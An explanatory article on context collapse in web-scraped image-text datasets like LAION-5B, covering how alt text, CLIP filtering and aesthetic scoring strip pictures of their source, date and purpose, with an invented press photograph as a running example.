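# Context collapse in web-scraped image-text datasets such as LAION

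## What is an image-text dataset, and what is context collapse?

An image-text dataset is a large collection of pictures, or links to pictures, each stored with a short text. Developers use these datasets to train models that judge how well a text fits a picture, and image generators, which make new pictures from a written request. The largest public datasets hold billions of entries, too many for anyone to have looked at most of them. The best known is LAION-5B, 5.85 billion image links with captions that the non-profit organisation LAION released in 2022.

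A web picture's context is what a viewer of the original page could know beyond the picture and its caption: its source, date, author, surrounding text and purpose of publication. In a dataset, context collapse happens when pictures from different settings are combined without a record of those settings. The term predates these datasets and originally had a different meaning.

### One photograph and its caption

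An invented press photograph can serve as an example of the billions of real ones. It shows a woman waiting on a railway platform with a suitcase. Shelling has begun outside her town, and she is leaving on one of the last trains. Ten years later, a newspaper publishes the picture online with an article about the anniversary. The caption gives the town, the date and the photographer's name. In the page's code, which most readers never see, an editor has also typed "Woman with suitcase at station, archive photo".

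The words in the code are alt text. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes the ordinary uses of alt text. A screen reader may read it aloud to a person who cannot see the picture, and a search engine may use it to index the page. Some website owners fill it with search keywords or product tags instead. LAION's makers used the alt text as the caption and joined it to the picture's link to form an image-text pair. The newspaper's own caption, the line under the photograph with the town and the date, is not part of the pair.

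LAION's makers found the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008. Its operators publish a new snapshot about once a month, and each snapshot held around 3 billion pages at the time of the LAION-5B paper.

### The models that use the pairs

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures and texts get lists of the same length, so a computer can compare them. During training, OpenAI fed the model batches of image-text pairs and adjusted it so that the embedding of each picture moved closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

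cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. LAION's makers kept a pair only if its score passed a threshold. The platform photograph would probably do well against its alt text, and so would an advertisement for luggage that somebody shot at a station. The score depends on the picture and the words alone, so it cannot register why either picture exists.

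A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some at each step, guided by the user's text. If the platform photograph is in the training set, the model's only information from it about the evacuation is the pixels and seven words of alt text.

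### Where the phrase comes from

The term "context collapse" comes from the study of how people present themselves to one another. It draws mainly on *No Sense of Place* (1985), in which Joshua Meyrowitz argued that radio and television had merged social situations that used to be separate. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, retell Meyrowitz's example of Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power advocate, who spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. On television Carmichael faced both audiences at once and had to choose one style. He used the one he used with black audiences, which engaged black viewers and alienated white ones.

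In a 2002 thesis at the MIT Media Lab, danah boyd applied the idea to the internet under the name "collapsed contexts". Talks in the next two years extended it to Friendster, an early social network where groups with little in common discovered they were sharing a site. The anthropologist Michael Wesch used "context collapse" in the title of a 2009 article about people talking to a webcam. Marwick and boyd then gave the phrase its usual sense in their paper, which says that Twitter "flattens multiple audiences into one".

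For that paper, Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and received 226 responses from 181 people. Many avoided posting anything that a parent or employer should not see. Others carefully balanced personal and professional posts. The sample was not meant to be representative, but the replies show that the term covered speakers who know or suspect that the wrong people may be listening and adjust what they say.

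Applying the phrase "context collapse" to datasets extends its meaning. On Twitter, one person's words reach several audiences, whereas a dataset gathers pictures that many people made for many audiences. Nobody adjusts to this, because the photographer, the newspaper editor and the woman on the platform don't know it is happening. Both cases remove a boundary that used to help people interpret what they saw.

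Writers on datasets have tended to describe context collapse without using the phrase. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio comes close to using it. In *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 2*, Salvaggio (2024) wrote that the relationship between description and content "collapsed" when the company Stability AI treated LAION-5B's list of links as a supply of training pictures, and that "the context was never considered". Here "collapsed" refers to the loss of the difference between a list of pictures and the pictures themselves. In *Context, Consent, and Control*, Salvaggio (2024) also objected that the word "data" covers both a website's record of clicks and an archive of family photographs. *The Hypothetical Image*, an essay in Salvaggio's newsletter Cybernetic Forests, uses the phrase "documentation stripped of context" to describe what a search for "archives" turned up in LAION-5B.

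Privacy scholars have brought the term itself closer to this use. PrivaCI is a symposium on the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A 2026 report from the symposium lists context collapse among the speakers' concerns about AI, along with secondary and future uses of data, but it refers to personal information in general rather than captioned pictures. *Context Collapse* (2026) instead connects the phrase with model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train models on the output of other models.

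### Loss, merging and misuse

A picture can lose its context without being in a dataset. If someone saves the platform photograph to a laptop without the article, nobody who opens the file a few years later can tell whether the woman is fleeing or going on holiday. Old prints at a flea market have lost their context in the same way. Such loss happens to one picture at a time, and a researcher can check for it by comparing what survives with the page where the picture first appeared.

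Context collapse in a dataset requires both the loss of context and the merging of many pictures. Merging puts the platform photograph in a collection with the luggage advertisement, a snapshot from a family trip and a still from a television drama, all with "woman" and "suitcase" in their captions. This alone need not destroy any information, since a picture agency can keep wars and fashion shows in one archive and still look up who took each photograph, where and when. Salvaggio's *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 1* (2024) draws a similar distinction about the photo-sharing site Flickr. It describes Flickr as an archive that preserves the context of each item, and as a dataset when the same material is treated at a scale where individual details become less important.

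Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, although people often call it "taking a picture out of context". *MMSys'21 Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (Aneja, Riegler and colleagues, 2021) covers genuine photographs shared with misleading claims. One example shows President Obama and Anthony Fauci learning about an Ebola vaccine at a National Institutes of Health laboratory in Maryland in 2014. A second caption in circulation falsely placed the scene in a Wuhan laboratory in 2015.

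The pair made from the platform photograph has no such fault, since a woman with a suitcase really was at a station. Aneja and colleagues gave competitors a baseline detector that compares two captions for the same picture. It works out which object each caption refers to, and flags the captions when both refer to the same object but differ in meaning. It labelled 82% of the test cases correctly. On web pairs, such a detector would flag nothing when an evacuation and an advertisement share an accurate caption.

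The original page did not settle what the picture meant. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* stresses that images are open to reinterpretation and can mean different things depending on who looks at them and where. Even the invented newspaper was reusing its photograph ten years later, for an anniversary. But a reader who disputes the newspaper's account can start from the date, place and name on the page, which someone with only the image-text pair doesn't have.

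### From ImageNet to CommonPool

Computer vision researchers first built their collections by paying people to label pictures. ImageNet, which appeared in 2009 and grew to 14 million pictures, sorted each one into a category such as a breed of dog. For MS-COCO, annotators described about 330,000 pictures. The labels were good but slow to produce, and they had little to do with where a picture came from. Nearly half of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, according to a count by Nicolas Malevé that Salvaggio cites, but a label like "suitcase" would not record that. Pictures were therefore losing their context in datasets well before LAION. Alt text can even preserve some of it, as "archive photo" does, because its author could see the page, while a hired annotator usually had only the picture.

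In June 2014, Yahoo Labs released YFCC100M, a list of 99.2 million photographs by 578,268 Flickr members, along with some videos. The members had already written titles, tags and descriptions, so Yahoo needed no annotators. The list also recorded camera types and, for some pictures, the location. Every photograph carried a Creative Commons licence that required credit. But the text often had little to do with what was visible in the picture, because members had not written it for machines. OpenAI's researchers kept only the usable part, about 15 million pictures.

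Other teams turned to alt text. Google's Conceptual Captions datasets paired web images with cleaned alt text, first 3 million pairs and later 12 million. OpenAI gathered 400 million pairs to train CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues report that CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet's labels, up from 11.5% for the best earlier attempt of that kind. OpenAI released the model but not the data, and Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, describes the company as not forthcoming about what CLIP was trained on.

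Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 in response to that secrecy, to make open datasets and models. LAION-400M, released that year, matched the size of CLIP's private set. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. In 2023 DataComp, a project to compare ways of filtering such data, released CommonPool with 12.8 billion pairs.

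| Dataset | First released | Size | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | 14 million pictures | Categories chosen by annotators |
| MS-COCO | 2014 | 330,000 pictures | Descriptions by annotators |
| YFCC100M | 2014 | 99.2 million photographs | Titles, tags and descriptions by Flickr members |
| CLIP's training set | Never (in use by 2021) | 400 million pairs | Text found online |
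| LAION-400M | 2021 | 400 million pairs | Alt text |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs | Alt text |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion pairs | Alt text |

GenLaw, a group that works on law and generative AI, points out that no creator of a dataset this large can know the content, source and context of every item. Schuhmann and colleagues, who built LAION-5B, called it unfinished, recommended it for academic research only, and advised against using it in deployed systems without a careful study of the resulting models' behaviour and biases.

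### Which generators trained on LAION

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion is the clearest example of a model trained on LAION data. Schuhmann and colleagues report that its first public version was trained on LAION-5B's English pairs, a high-resolution subset and a subset of pictures that a model had rated as attractive. They also report that Google trained its 2022 image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, which the research model VQ-Diffusion also used.

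Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) write in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that it is hard to assess how much contemporary generators rely on LAION, because developers have become wary of disclosing their training data. Their example is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024. Its documentation describes "a wide variety of data", some of it synthetic and some filtered from public sources, but does not name any dataset. They suspect that developers have become less open because of growing scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers. LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, as 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

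LAION can also affect a generator that never trained on its pictures. The model that rated pictures for attractiveness is public, and Taylor and colleagues note that companies have used it to select pictures for their internal datasets.

Midjourney is one of the most popular generators, but its use of LAION-5B is disputed. Salvaggio writes in Tech Policy Press that its pictures, like Stable Diffusion's, come from LAION-5B, but this is a commentator's statement, not a disclosure by the company. This matters for *The Hypothetical Image* because Salvaggio made that essay's picture with Midjourney and then looked for its sources in LAION-5B.

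## What is lost between the web page and the dataset?

The platform photograph can enter LAION-5B without anyone at LAION reading the newspaper's article. Common Crawl publishes copies of web pages, along with metadata files in a format called WAT. Schuhmann and colleagues searched the WAT files for image tags, the code that tells a browser where to fetch a picture. They kept only tags with alt text, such as the platform photograph's.

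A language detector, CLD3, then sorted the texts into English, other languages and texts whose language it could not identify, often names of products or places. *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation by Buschek and Thorp for Knowing Machines, counted 34,270,773 captions labelled as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. Most of the captions they checked were in English or some other language. Such mislabelling affected the later filtering, because LAION scored English pairs with a different model and a stricter cut-off than all other pairs.

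About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures, working through batches of 10,000 links. LAION sampled each batch from a database of about 500 million links to avoid sending too many requests to any one website at once. If a newspaper had published ten photographs of an evacuation on one page, they would have become ten separate entries, and LAION-5B would not record that they had appeared together.

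LAION dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It also dropped links it had already processed and images so large they might be an attack on its computers. The platform photograph would pass these checks. Its alt text has 45 characters. The median English caption has 54, according to Romain Beaumont's 2022 announcement of the dataset on LAION's website. The main remaining test was the comparison with CLIP, and LAION stored each passing pair as a row in a table.

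### What the row contains

The values below are invented, but the fields are the ones that Schuhmann and colleagues list.

| Field | Entry for the platform photograph |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A whole number |
| Image address | A link to the file on the newspaper's image server |
| Text | Woman with suitcase at station, archive photo |
| Width and height | 800 by 533 pixels |
| Similarity between picture and text | 0.31 |
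| Estimated probability of a watermark | 0.04 |
| Estimated probability of unsafe content | 0.01 |

Rows in the multilingual part of the dataset also have a language label. The photograph itself is not in the row. Anyone who wants to train a model on the photograph has to download it from the newspaper's server, and LAION does not guarantee that it will still be there.

The newspaper's page also had a headline, an article about the anniversary, and a caption with the town, the date and the photographer's name. A reader could see which newspaper had published the article and when, and whether it had added a correction. The row has no field for any of this, or for the page's address. The words "archive photo" are the only sign that the picture is older than the article, and they are in the dataset only because an editor typed them into the alt text.

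In its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, LAION answered "No" when asked whether any information is missing from individual entries. This is defensible if the question is about empty fields, since every row has a link and a text. But the answer also shows that LAION defined an entry as a picture and its alt text, and treated the page only as the place where its software found them. LAION did not save the raw data from before the filtering, so the rest of the page cannot be recovered from its own files. It filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, and according to the datasheet, it is impossible to know for certain how far back the material goes.

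The dataset keeps the image's address, which is a weak clue to the source. The address may contain the newspaper's name, the year or a descriptive file name. Often it leads only to a server that stores pictures for many different sites. Someone could search Common Crawl for pages that use the same address, but they would have to do this picture by picture and might find several pages that used the photograph for different purposes.

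Dates are especially hard to recover. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) searched the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web material, for 1 million image addresses from CommonPool and found a record for only 22.7% of them. The earliest record shows only that the file was online by that date. For the platform photograph, that record would date at best from the year of the anniversary article, ten years after the evacuation.

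### Why alt text is often not a description

A picture without alt text cannot enter the dataset. According to Buschek and Thorp, under 40% of web images have it. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, where only 22.1% of images lacked it. Home pages of popular sites probably get more care than the rest of the web, which may explain much of the difference. In the same survey, 10.9% of the images with alt text had a useless entry, such as "text" or "blank". LAION's five-character minimum would remove "text", but "blank" would go on to the next test.

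Even usable alt text often has a purpose other than description. Buschek and Thorp counted the pairs from three websites that supply a large share of LAION-5B:

| Website | Pairs in LAION-5B | How the alt text comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, where people collect and share pictures | Nearly 155 million | Users write it because the site turns it into the visible caption |
| Shopify, which hosts online shops | 140 million | Shop owners write it to rank higher in search results |
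| SlidePlayer, which hosts presentations | 72 million | The site appears to copy it automatically from the slides |

Together these sites account for about 6% of the dataset. One example from the investigation is a picture of sunglasses with the text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". A blind visitor would learn what the product is and who sells it, but little about what the picture looks like. Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B contains less about how people see the world than about how search engines see it.

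The conclusion fits Shopify best. Text from a slide may accurately record what the slide displays, and some Pinterest users describe their pictures well. But across the three sites, "caption" covers several kinds of writing. On the newspaper's page, "suitcase" helps a reader who cannot see the photograph. On a shop's page, the same word may be there to attract buyers and may appear with a close-up of a zip or a picture of a beach. The dataset puts both texts in the same field and doesn't record who wrote them or why.

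LAION relied on CLIP to remove the pairs whose text fitted the picture worst.

### How the CLIP cut-off works

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the text's. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the picture's embedding is (1, 0) and the text's is (7, 24), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 7. Treated as vectors, the embeddings have lengths 1 and 25, so the score is 7/(1 × 25), or 0.28.

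LAION used CLIP to score how closely each image matched its text. It removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and, using a multilingual version of CLIP, all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs, leaving just under 6 billion.

A score of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees between the two embeddings, so a pair can pass while scoring far below a perfect match. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 pairs in LAION-5B with a score above 0.5. Scores also depend on the version of CLIP. To keep the highest-scoring 30% of CommonPool, DataComp used a cut-off of 0.281 with the version LAION used for English and 0.243 with a larger one.

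Accounts differ on how LAION chose its cut-offs. Beaumont says people chose them by inspecting test results, while Buschek and Thorp say LAION trained a model on samples from Common Crawl and compared it against benchmarks such as ImageNet. Both methods favor captions that name what is visible, without checking where a picture came from.

The scores in the next table are invented to show what this test can and cannot detect.

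| Picture | Text | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform photograph | Woman with suitcase at station, archive photo | 0.31 | Kept |
| Luggage advertisement | Woman with suitcase at station | 0.33 | Kept |
| Platform photograph | Woman with suitcase leaving for her summer holiday | 0.30 | Kept |
| Platform photograph | One of the last to get out before the town fell | 0.23 | Removed |
| Platform photograph | Scan 0417 final version | 0.15 | Removed |

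The photograph and the advertisement both pass because their texts fit what is visible. The holiday caption is false but passes because it mentions a woman and a suitcase, and nothing in the image rules out a holiday. The fourth text is true and contains the most important fact about the photograph, but it names almost nothing visible in it. The filter is useful for the last row, where the text is only a file name.

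A real CLIP model might rank these texts differently. It can also respond to the look of a picture, so the words "war photograph" might raise the score of a grainy black-and-white scene or a still from a war film. A better model would still measure only how well the text and the picture match.

Schuhmann and colleagues filtered the pairs with a small version of CLIP because the larger ones were not available when they began. They warn that the small version may have kept more pairs with little or no connection between picture and text, and removed some good ones.

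Buschek and Thorp found that 937,489,831 pairs, 16% of LAION-5B, had scores within 0.01 of the cut-off. LAION could reasonably have set the cut-off a little higher or lower, and raising it by 0.01 would have removed all of these pairs. The score depends on the content of both the picture and its text, so Buschek and Thorp go too far when they add that what the pictures contain plays no role in deciding what stays.

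### Pictures that contain their own captions

The highest scores in LAION-5B mostly go to pictures whose alt text repeats writing in the picture, such as a book cover with its title as alt text. For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion pictures from the English part of the dataset and found writing in 54.6% of them. In about 61% of the pictures with writing, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly.

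To test whether writing in the pictures affected the score, researchers erased it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average score of pictures with writing fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing could also lower the score by damaging the picture, so they ran a second test in which they erased areas matching the positions of writing in other pictures. That lowered the average only to 0.326, which suggests that most of the original drop came from losing the words. Some pictures scored higher without their writing. The average after the writing was erased was still above LAION's cut-off, so many of these pairs would have passed anyway, but those near the cut-off may have needed the printed words to pass.

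Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, checked 500 LAION pairs by hand and sorted them by what connected the picture to its caption.

| What matched the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The scene or object, in a picture without writing | 46.7% |
| The scene or object, in a picture with unrelated writing | 9.8% |
| Both the scene or object and the writing | 19.1% |
| Only the writing | 20.7% |
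| Nothing | 3.7% |

In a fifth of the pairs, the caption matched only the words printed in the image. The pairs with no match typically came from missing image links. The sample is small, but its finding that about 40% of pictures contained writing related to the caption broadly matches the much larger count by Lin and colleagues.

The effect puts pictures without writing, which probably include most press photographs, at a disadvantage to posters, slides and advertisements with slogans. It can also preserve context by accident. If somebody had scanned the whole newspaper page, the picture would have included the headline and date, and alt text that repeated the headline could have earned a high score.

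Maini and colleagues designed a filter to reduce this advantage. It covers any writing in a picture, recomputes the CLIP score and drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. In one test on a pool of 64 million pairs, a model trained on the remaining half classified 32.5% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, against 26.3% for a model trained on the whole pool. The filter selects better examples of what things look like, but it does not recover the pictures' sources or purposes.

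### Who passes the CLIP filter

Hong and colleagues studied which people and places become rarer when CLIP selects the pairs. They took a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp had done. Then they calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept. LAION used the same method but with a different version of CLIP and different cut-offs, so the exact figures do not carry over to LAION-5B.

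Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, compared with 30% for all captions and 48% for captions in English. The English figure is the better comparison because both words are English. OpenAI had trained CLIP on English text, so an advantage for English was to be expected.

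The results for faces were different. Amazon's face-analysis software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 pictures. Pictures with faces it classified as male outnumbered those with faces it classified as female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group that is already scarcer loses a larger share of its pictures. Among the young, however, pictures of girls and young women were more common and passed the filter more often.

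The pattern also did not hold for race. The researchers grouped faces by how closely their CLIP embeddings matched those of photographs of people who had stated their own race. The white group was the largest, at 66.8% of faces, but passed less often than the Black and Latino groups. The Asian group had the lowest pass rate.

Websites with country-code domains from outside the West also generally had lower pass rates. Part of this gap comes from the advantage for English. It shrank when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, but remained in some comparisons.

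The result most relevant to context collapse is that stock-photo sites, which sell pictures for general use, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. Well-known news sites also did better than average, especially American and British ones, but the broader category of news and media did worse. Stock-photo sites probably did well because agencies describe pictures plainly, so that customers can find them by searching for what they show. A stock photograph of a woman with a suitcase has little context to lose, because the agency wants it to suit as many uses as possible. Such pictures were a fairly small category in the unfiltered pool, but the filter raises their share. So filtering changes the mix of pictures paired with a given word, in addition to whatever context each picture has lost.

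These findings are correlations. Software estimated the gender, age and race groups, and such software is less accurate for some groups than for others. A group might also have a high pass rate because its pictures come from websites with careful alt text. Hong and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from bias in CLIP itself. Either way, filtering changes the mixture of pairs used to train a model.

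### The aesthetic subsets

Many developers of image generators wanted only the attractive pictures in LAION-5B. LAION selected these with another model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses a picture's CLIP embedding to estimate how people would rate it if asked how much they like it on a scale from 1 to 10.

Sources give very different sizes for the resulting subset because several subsets exist. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) lists six made with the second version of the predictor, and LAION also published two made with the first.

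| Version of the predictor | Score required | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 7 | 120 million |
| First | Above 8 | 8 million |
| Second | 4.5 or higher | 1.2 billion |
| Second | 4.75 or higher | 939 million |
| Second | 5 or higher | 600 million |
| Second | 6 or higher | 12 million |
| Second | 6.25 or higher | 3 million |
| Second | 6.5 or higher | 625,000 |

The second-version subsets overlap, so the pairs that score 6 or higher are also in the subset for 5 or higher. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The first gave 120 million pairs a score above 7, the figure reported in the LAION-5B paper, while the second gave only 625,000 a score of 6.5 or higher. Buschek and Thorp call the 600-million subset the smallest, but three of the second-version subsets are smaller. Schuhmann writes that Stable Diffusion's developers used the 600-million subset to train the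 model's first version.

Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the second version to three collections totaling 428,632 pictures. About 60% were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures, for which the 50 most active volunteers had supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The rest were pictures of logos, rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann chose the final model partly by eye, preferring the pictures it ranked highest even though some alternatives predicted the ratings slightly better.

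The ratings had also lost context. DPChallenge members rated each photograph as an entry in a themed contest, and the researchers who first collected the votes found that contests on themes such as fear tended to receive lower scores. They warned that the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the circumstances of the vote. LAION trained its predictor on average scores without the themes. A picture of an evacuation might therefore get a low score because its subject is distressing, although Taylor and colleagues did not test this on news photographs.

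They compared the captions of LAION pictures that scored above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Captions that mentioned women were more likely to be above the cut-off than chance would predict, while those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be below it. Captions that mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists also did better than captions that mentioned Jews or Muslims. Some counts were very small. Only 20 captions above the cut-off contained "lesbian" or "lesbians", compared with 15,706 for "woman" or "women".

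Among pictures with a score of at least 4.5, the most common websites were mainly shops, stock-photo agencies and hosting services. Above 6.5, a much larger share came from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and SmugMug. The 25 most common websites supplied 36% of the pictures scoring at least 4.5 and 52% of those scoring above 6.5.

Because captions are a poor guide to what a picture is, Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, whose records give the culture and medium of each work. Only 177 images scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or African, Oceanian and ancient American art.

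The medium explains part of this result, which Taylor and colleagues see as a preference for Western and Japanese art. Greek and Roman art had no images above the line either, and European sculpture and decorative arts had one out of 37,709. The predictor generally gave low scores to photographs of objects. In a second collection, mostly modern Western paintings, realistic style made a large difference. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

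A developer who uses the 6.5 cut-off therefore gets a collection with more portraits, landscapes and city views. The platform photograph might qualify as a realistic picture of a person. If it did, the filter would select it for its looks and place it alongside the work of portrait photographers, with the same seven words of alt text.

### Why LAION automated the work

LAION automated its work mainly because of the dataset's scale. Buschek and Thorp calculate that a person who looked at each picture for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would need 781 years. Schuhmann and colleagues describe human control as intractable at this size and CLIP as a cheap substitute. LAION hired no crowdworkers, and unpaid volunteers built the dataset.

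LAION also wanted to study what happens when developers train models on largely uncurated web data. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that an open dataset lets researchers look for its faults, and they published a search tool for this. They accepted that filtering with CLIP would bring CLIP's flaws and biases into the data. The audits support their case for openness, since Taylor and colleagues could compare the captions of pairs scoring above and below 6.5 only because the pairs and their scores were public.

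LAION advised against using the dataset in deployed systems for the same reason. Beaumont explained that basic research on the safety of such models was still under way. The datasheet is stricter and says that nobody should use the dataset as it stands to put a model into production.

LAION's other work made the data easier to use in image generators. LAION described image generation as the intended use of the first aesthetic subsets, and it supplied the later ones to the team that trained Stable Diffusion. Stability AI was one of LAION-5B's sponsors. This doesn't strictly contradict the advice, since researchers also build generators, but LAION had no way to restrict a public dataset to research.

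OpenAI had similarly warned in CLIP's documentation that every deployed use of the model, commercial or not, was out of scope. Hong and colleagues argue that using CLIP to choose the training data for a deployed generator is such a use.

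## Why does one word bring together unrelated photographs?

Until the end of 2023, several websites let anyone type a word and see matching pictures from LAION-5B. Salvaggio used one of them to look for the sources of the Midjourney picture in *The Hypothetical Image*. Midjourney had generated the picture from the prompt "seance of the digital archive". It shows a young girl in a dark room with a red lamp, a pile of photographs and more photographs on the wall.

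In the Cybernetic Forests essay, Salvaggio writes that LAION-5B's results for "archives" included scenes of destruction from the First World War, portraits of people killed in the Holocaust, and photographs of soldiers from the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces, on holiday with their families. Salvaggio also attributes the lighting in the generated picture to *Riverdale*, a television series with characters from the Archie comics.

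Other words gave similar mixtures. Salvaggio (2024) reports in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* that the pictures for "hero" included Nazi soldiers. In *Critical Topics*, Salvaggio's lecture course on AI images, a search for photographs of a brave person returned a boy from the Hitler Youth who had received a medal for bravery. Salvaggio supposes that the original page mentioned the medal as a fact, without praising the boy, and that LAION removed the surrounding context.

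The caption may have kept more of the context than that. The stock agency Alamy sells what appears to be the same photograph, under a title that mentions the Hitler Youth, Berlin and 1945 and describes the boy's loyalty as "misplaced". If LAION stored this title, most of the context survived, and the photograph still came up in a search for brave people. That would mean a search for one word can bring together unrelated photographs even when their captions explain them well.

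### What a search page can show

The "archive" search cannot trace the generated picture to particular photographs. Midjourney's training data is not public, and Salvaggio says that the company changed LAION's data in ways outsiders cannot check. Salvaggio also warns that the search results are "not one-to-one translations" into the generated picture. The link to *Riverdale* is weaker still, because the essay includes captions for the three historical groups of pictures but no search result for the series.

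The results also depend on how the search works. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION's own search page used an index of CLIP embeddings. Such a search turns the typed word into an embedding and returns the entries with the closest embeddings, so a picture can rank highly even if its caption doesn't contain the word. None of the three captions that Salvaggio quotes contains "archive". Salvaggio may have shortened them, or CLIP may place old black-and-white photographs near that word. In the second case, the results reflect CLIP's associations as much as LAION's captions.

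A search page shows only the top matches. Salvaggio makes this point about the word "American", noting that the lecture covers only a few pages of what were probably hundreds of pages of results. The first page of results for "archives" would look the same whether the First World War pictures were typical of the word's entries or a tiny share of them.

Counting captions gives a better picture of a whole distribution than a page of search results, which cannot show each region's share. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) used software to assign captions from the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned reissue of LAION's data, to countries. Of the assigned captions for "house", 60.8% belonged to Europe and 22.0% to North America, against 2.8% for Africa and 0.5% for South America. But the count covers only geography, so it would not distinguish a house in an estate agent's listing from one in a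 report on shelling in the same country.

### Words that do not describe the picture

Captions can correctly use the same word for unrelated things because some words have several senses. Shirali and Hardt (2024) found this with "puma" in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, lists "puma" as another name for the cougar, but on the web it usually means the sportswear brand. When Shirali and Hardt compared LAION captions containing "puma" with the dictionary definition of the animal, the least similar captions were mostly about the brand.

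Other words describe a picture's place on a website or in a collection. On the invented newspaper's page, "archive photo" means that the platform photograph came from the paper's files. Football clubs and film studios keep files too, so "archive" can be attached to nearly any stored picture. The most frequent caption in LAION's English pairs is "Front Cover", which *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counted about a million times. That caption identifies a part of a book or magazine but doesn't describe what the cover shows.

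"Patent Drawing" works in the same way. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it appeared 10,027 times in a random sample from LAION-400M. One such drawing might show a corkscrew and the next a machine gun. A few captions are errors. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) gives the example "product.metadata.name", apparently a placeholder that a shop's software should have replaced with a product's name.

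Real events and works of fiction can share a name. The *Titanic* sank in 1912, and James Cameron's film *Titanic* came out in 1997. A photograph of survivors and a still of the film's actors can both be captioned "Titanic passengers", and LAION's table has no field for whether a scene really happened. Comparing the captions with a dictionary definition would help less here than with "puma", because the film is about the same ship.

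The second most frequent caption in the LAION-400M sample was "Throw Pillow", with 3,246 entries. The caption correctly names the product, but a shop can print a kitten or a battlefield on a pillow. Shops also add words to attract buyers. A luggage seller might add "wedding" or "vintage" to a listing, and the suitcase would share a word with wedding albums or old family photographs. Shop listings are common in the dataset, since Elazar and colleagues found that Shopify's image server alone supplies almost 6% of the English pairs.

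Captions that repeat writing in the picture, which Lin and colleagues counted, have a similar effect. A sale poster with "suitcase" in large letters can share that word with the platform photograph even if the poster shows no suitcase.

### Copies of pictures and copies of captions

When Salvaggio prompted Stable Diffusion with "typical American", it generated an image of a man with a flag painted on his face, a cowboy hat and a very large cup. A search of LAION for "American" showed the same meme four times near the top of the results. The meme included a Big Gulp, a large soft drink from 7-Eleven. Salvaggio argues in the lecture that such repetition gives one picture an outsized role.

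The mechanism is simple. If training uses every entry equally often, a picture with n copies gets n times as much use as a picture with one. Its share of the training examples for a word is

share = n / N,

where N is the number of entries with that word, copies included. In an invented collection of 1,000 pictures of Americans, four copies of the meme would make up 0.4% and 40 copies 4%. The cup in the generated picture fits Salvaggio's argument, but it could also come from other pictures of people with drinks.

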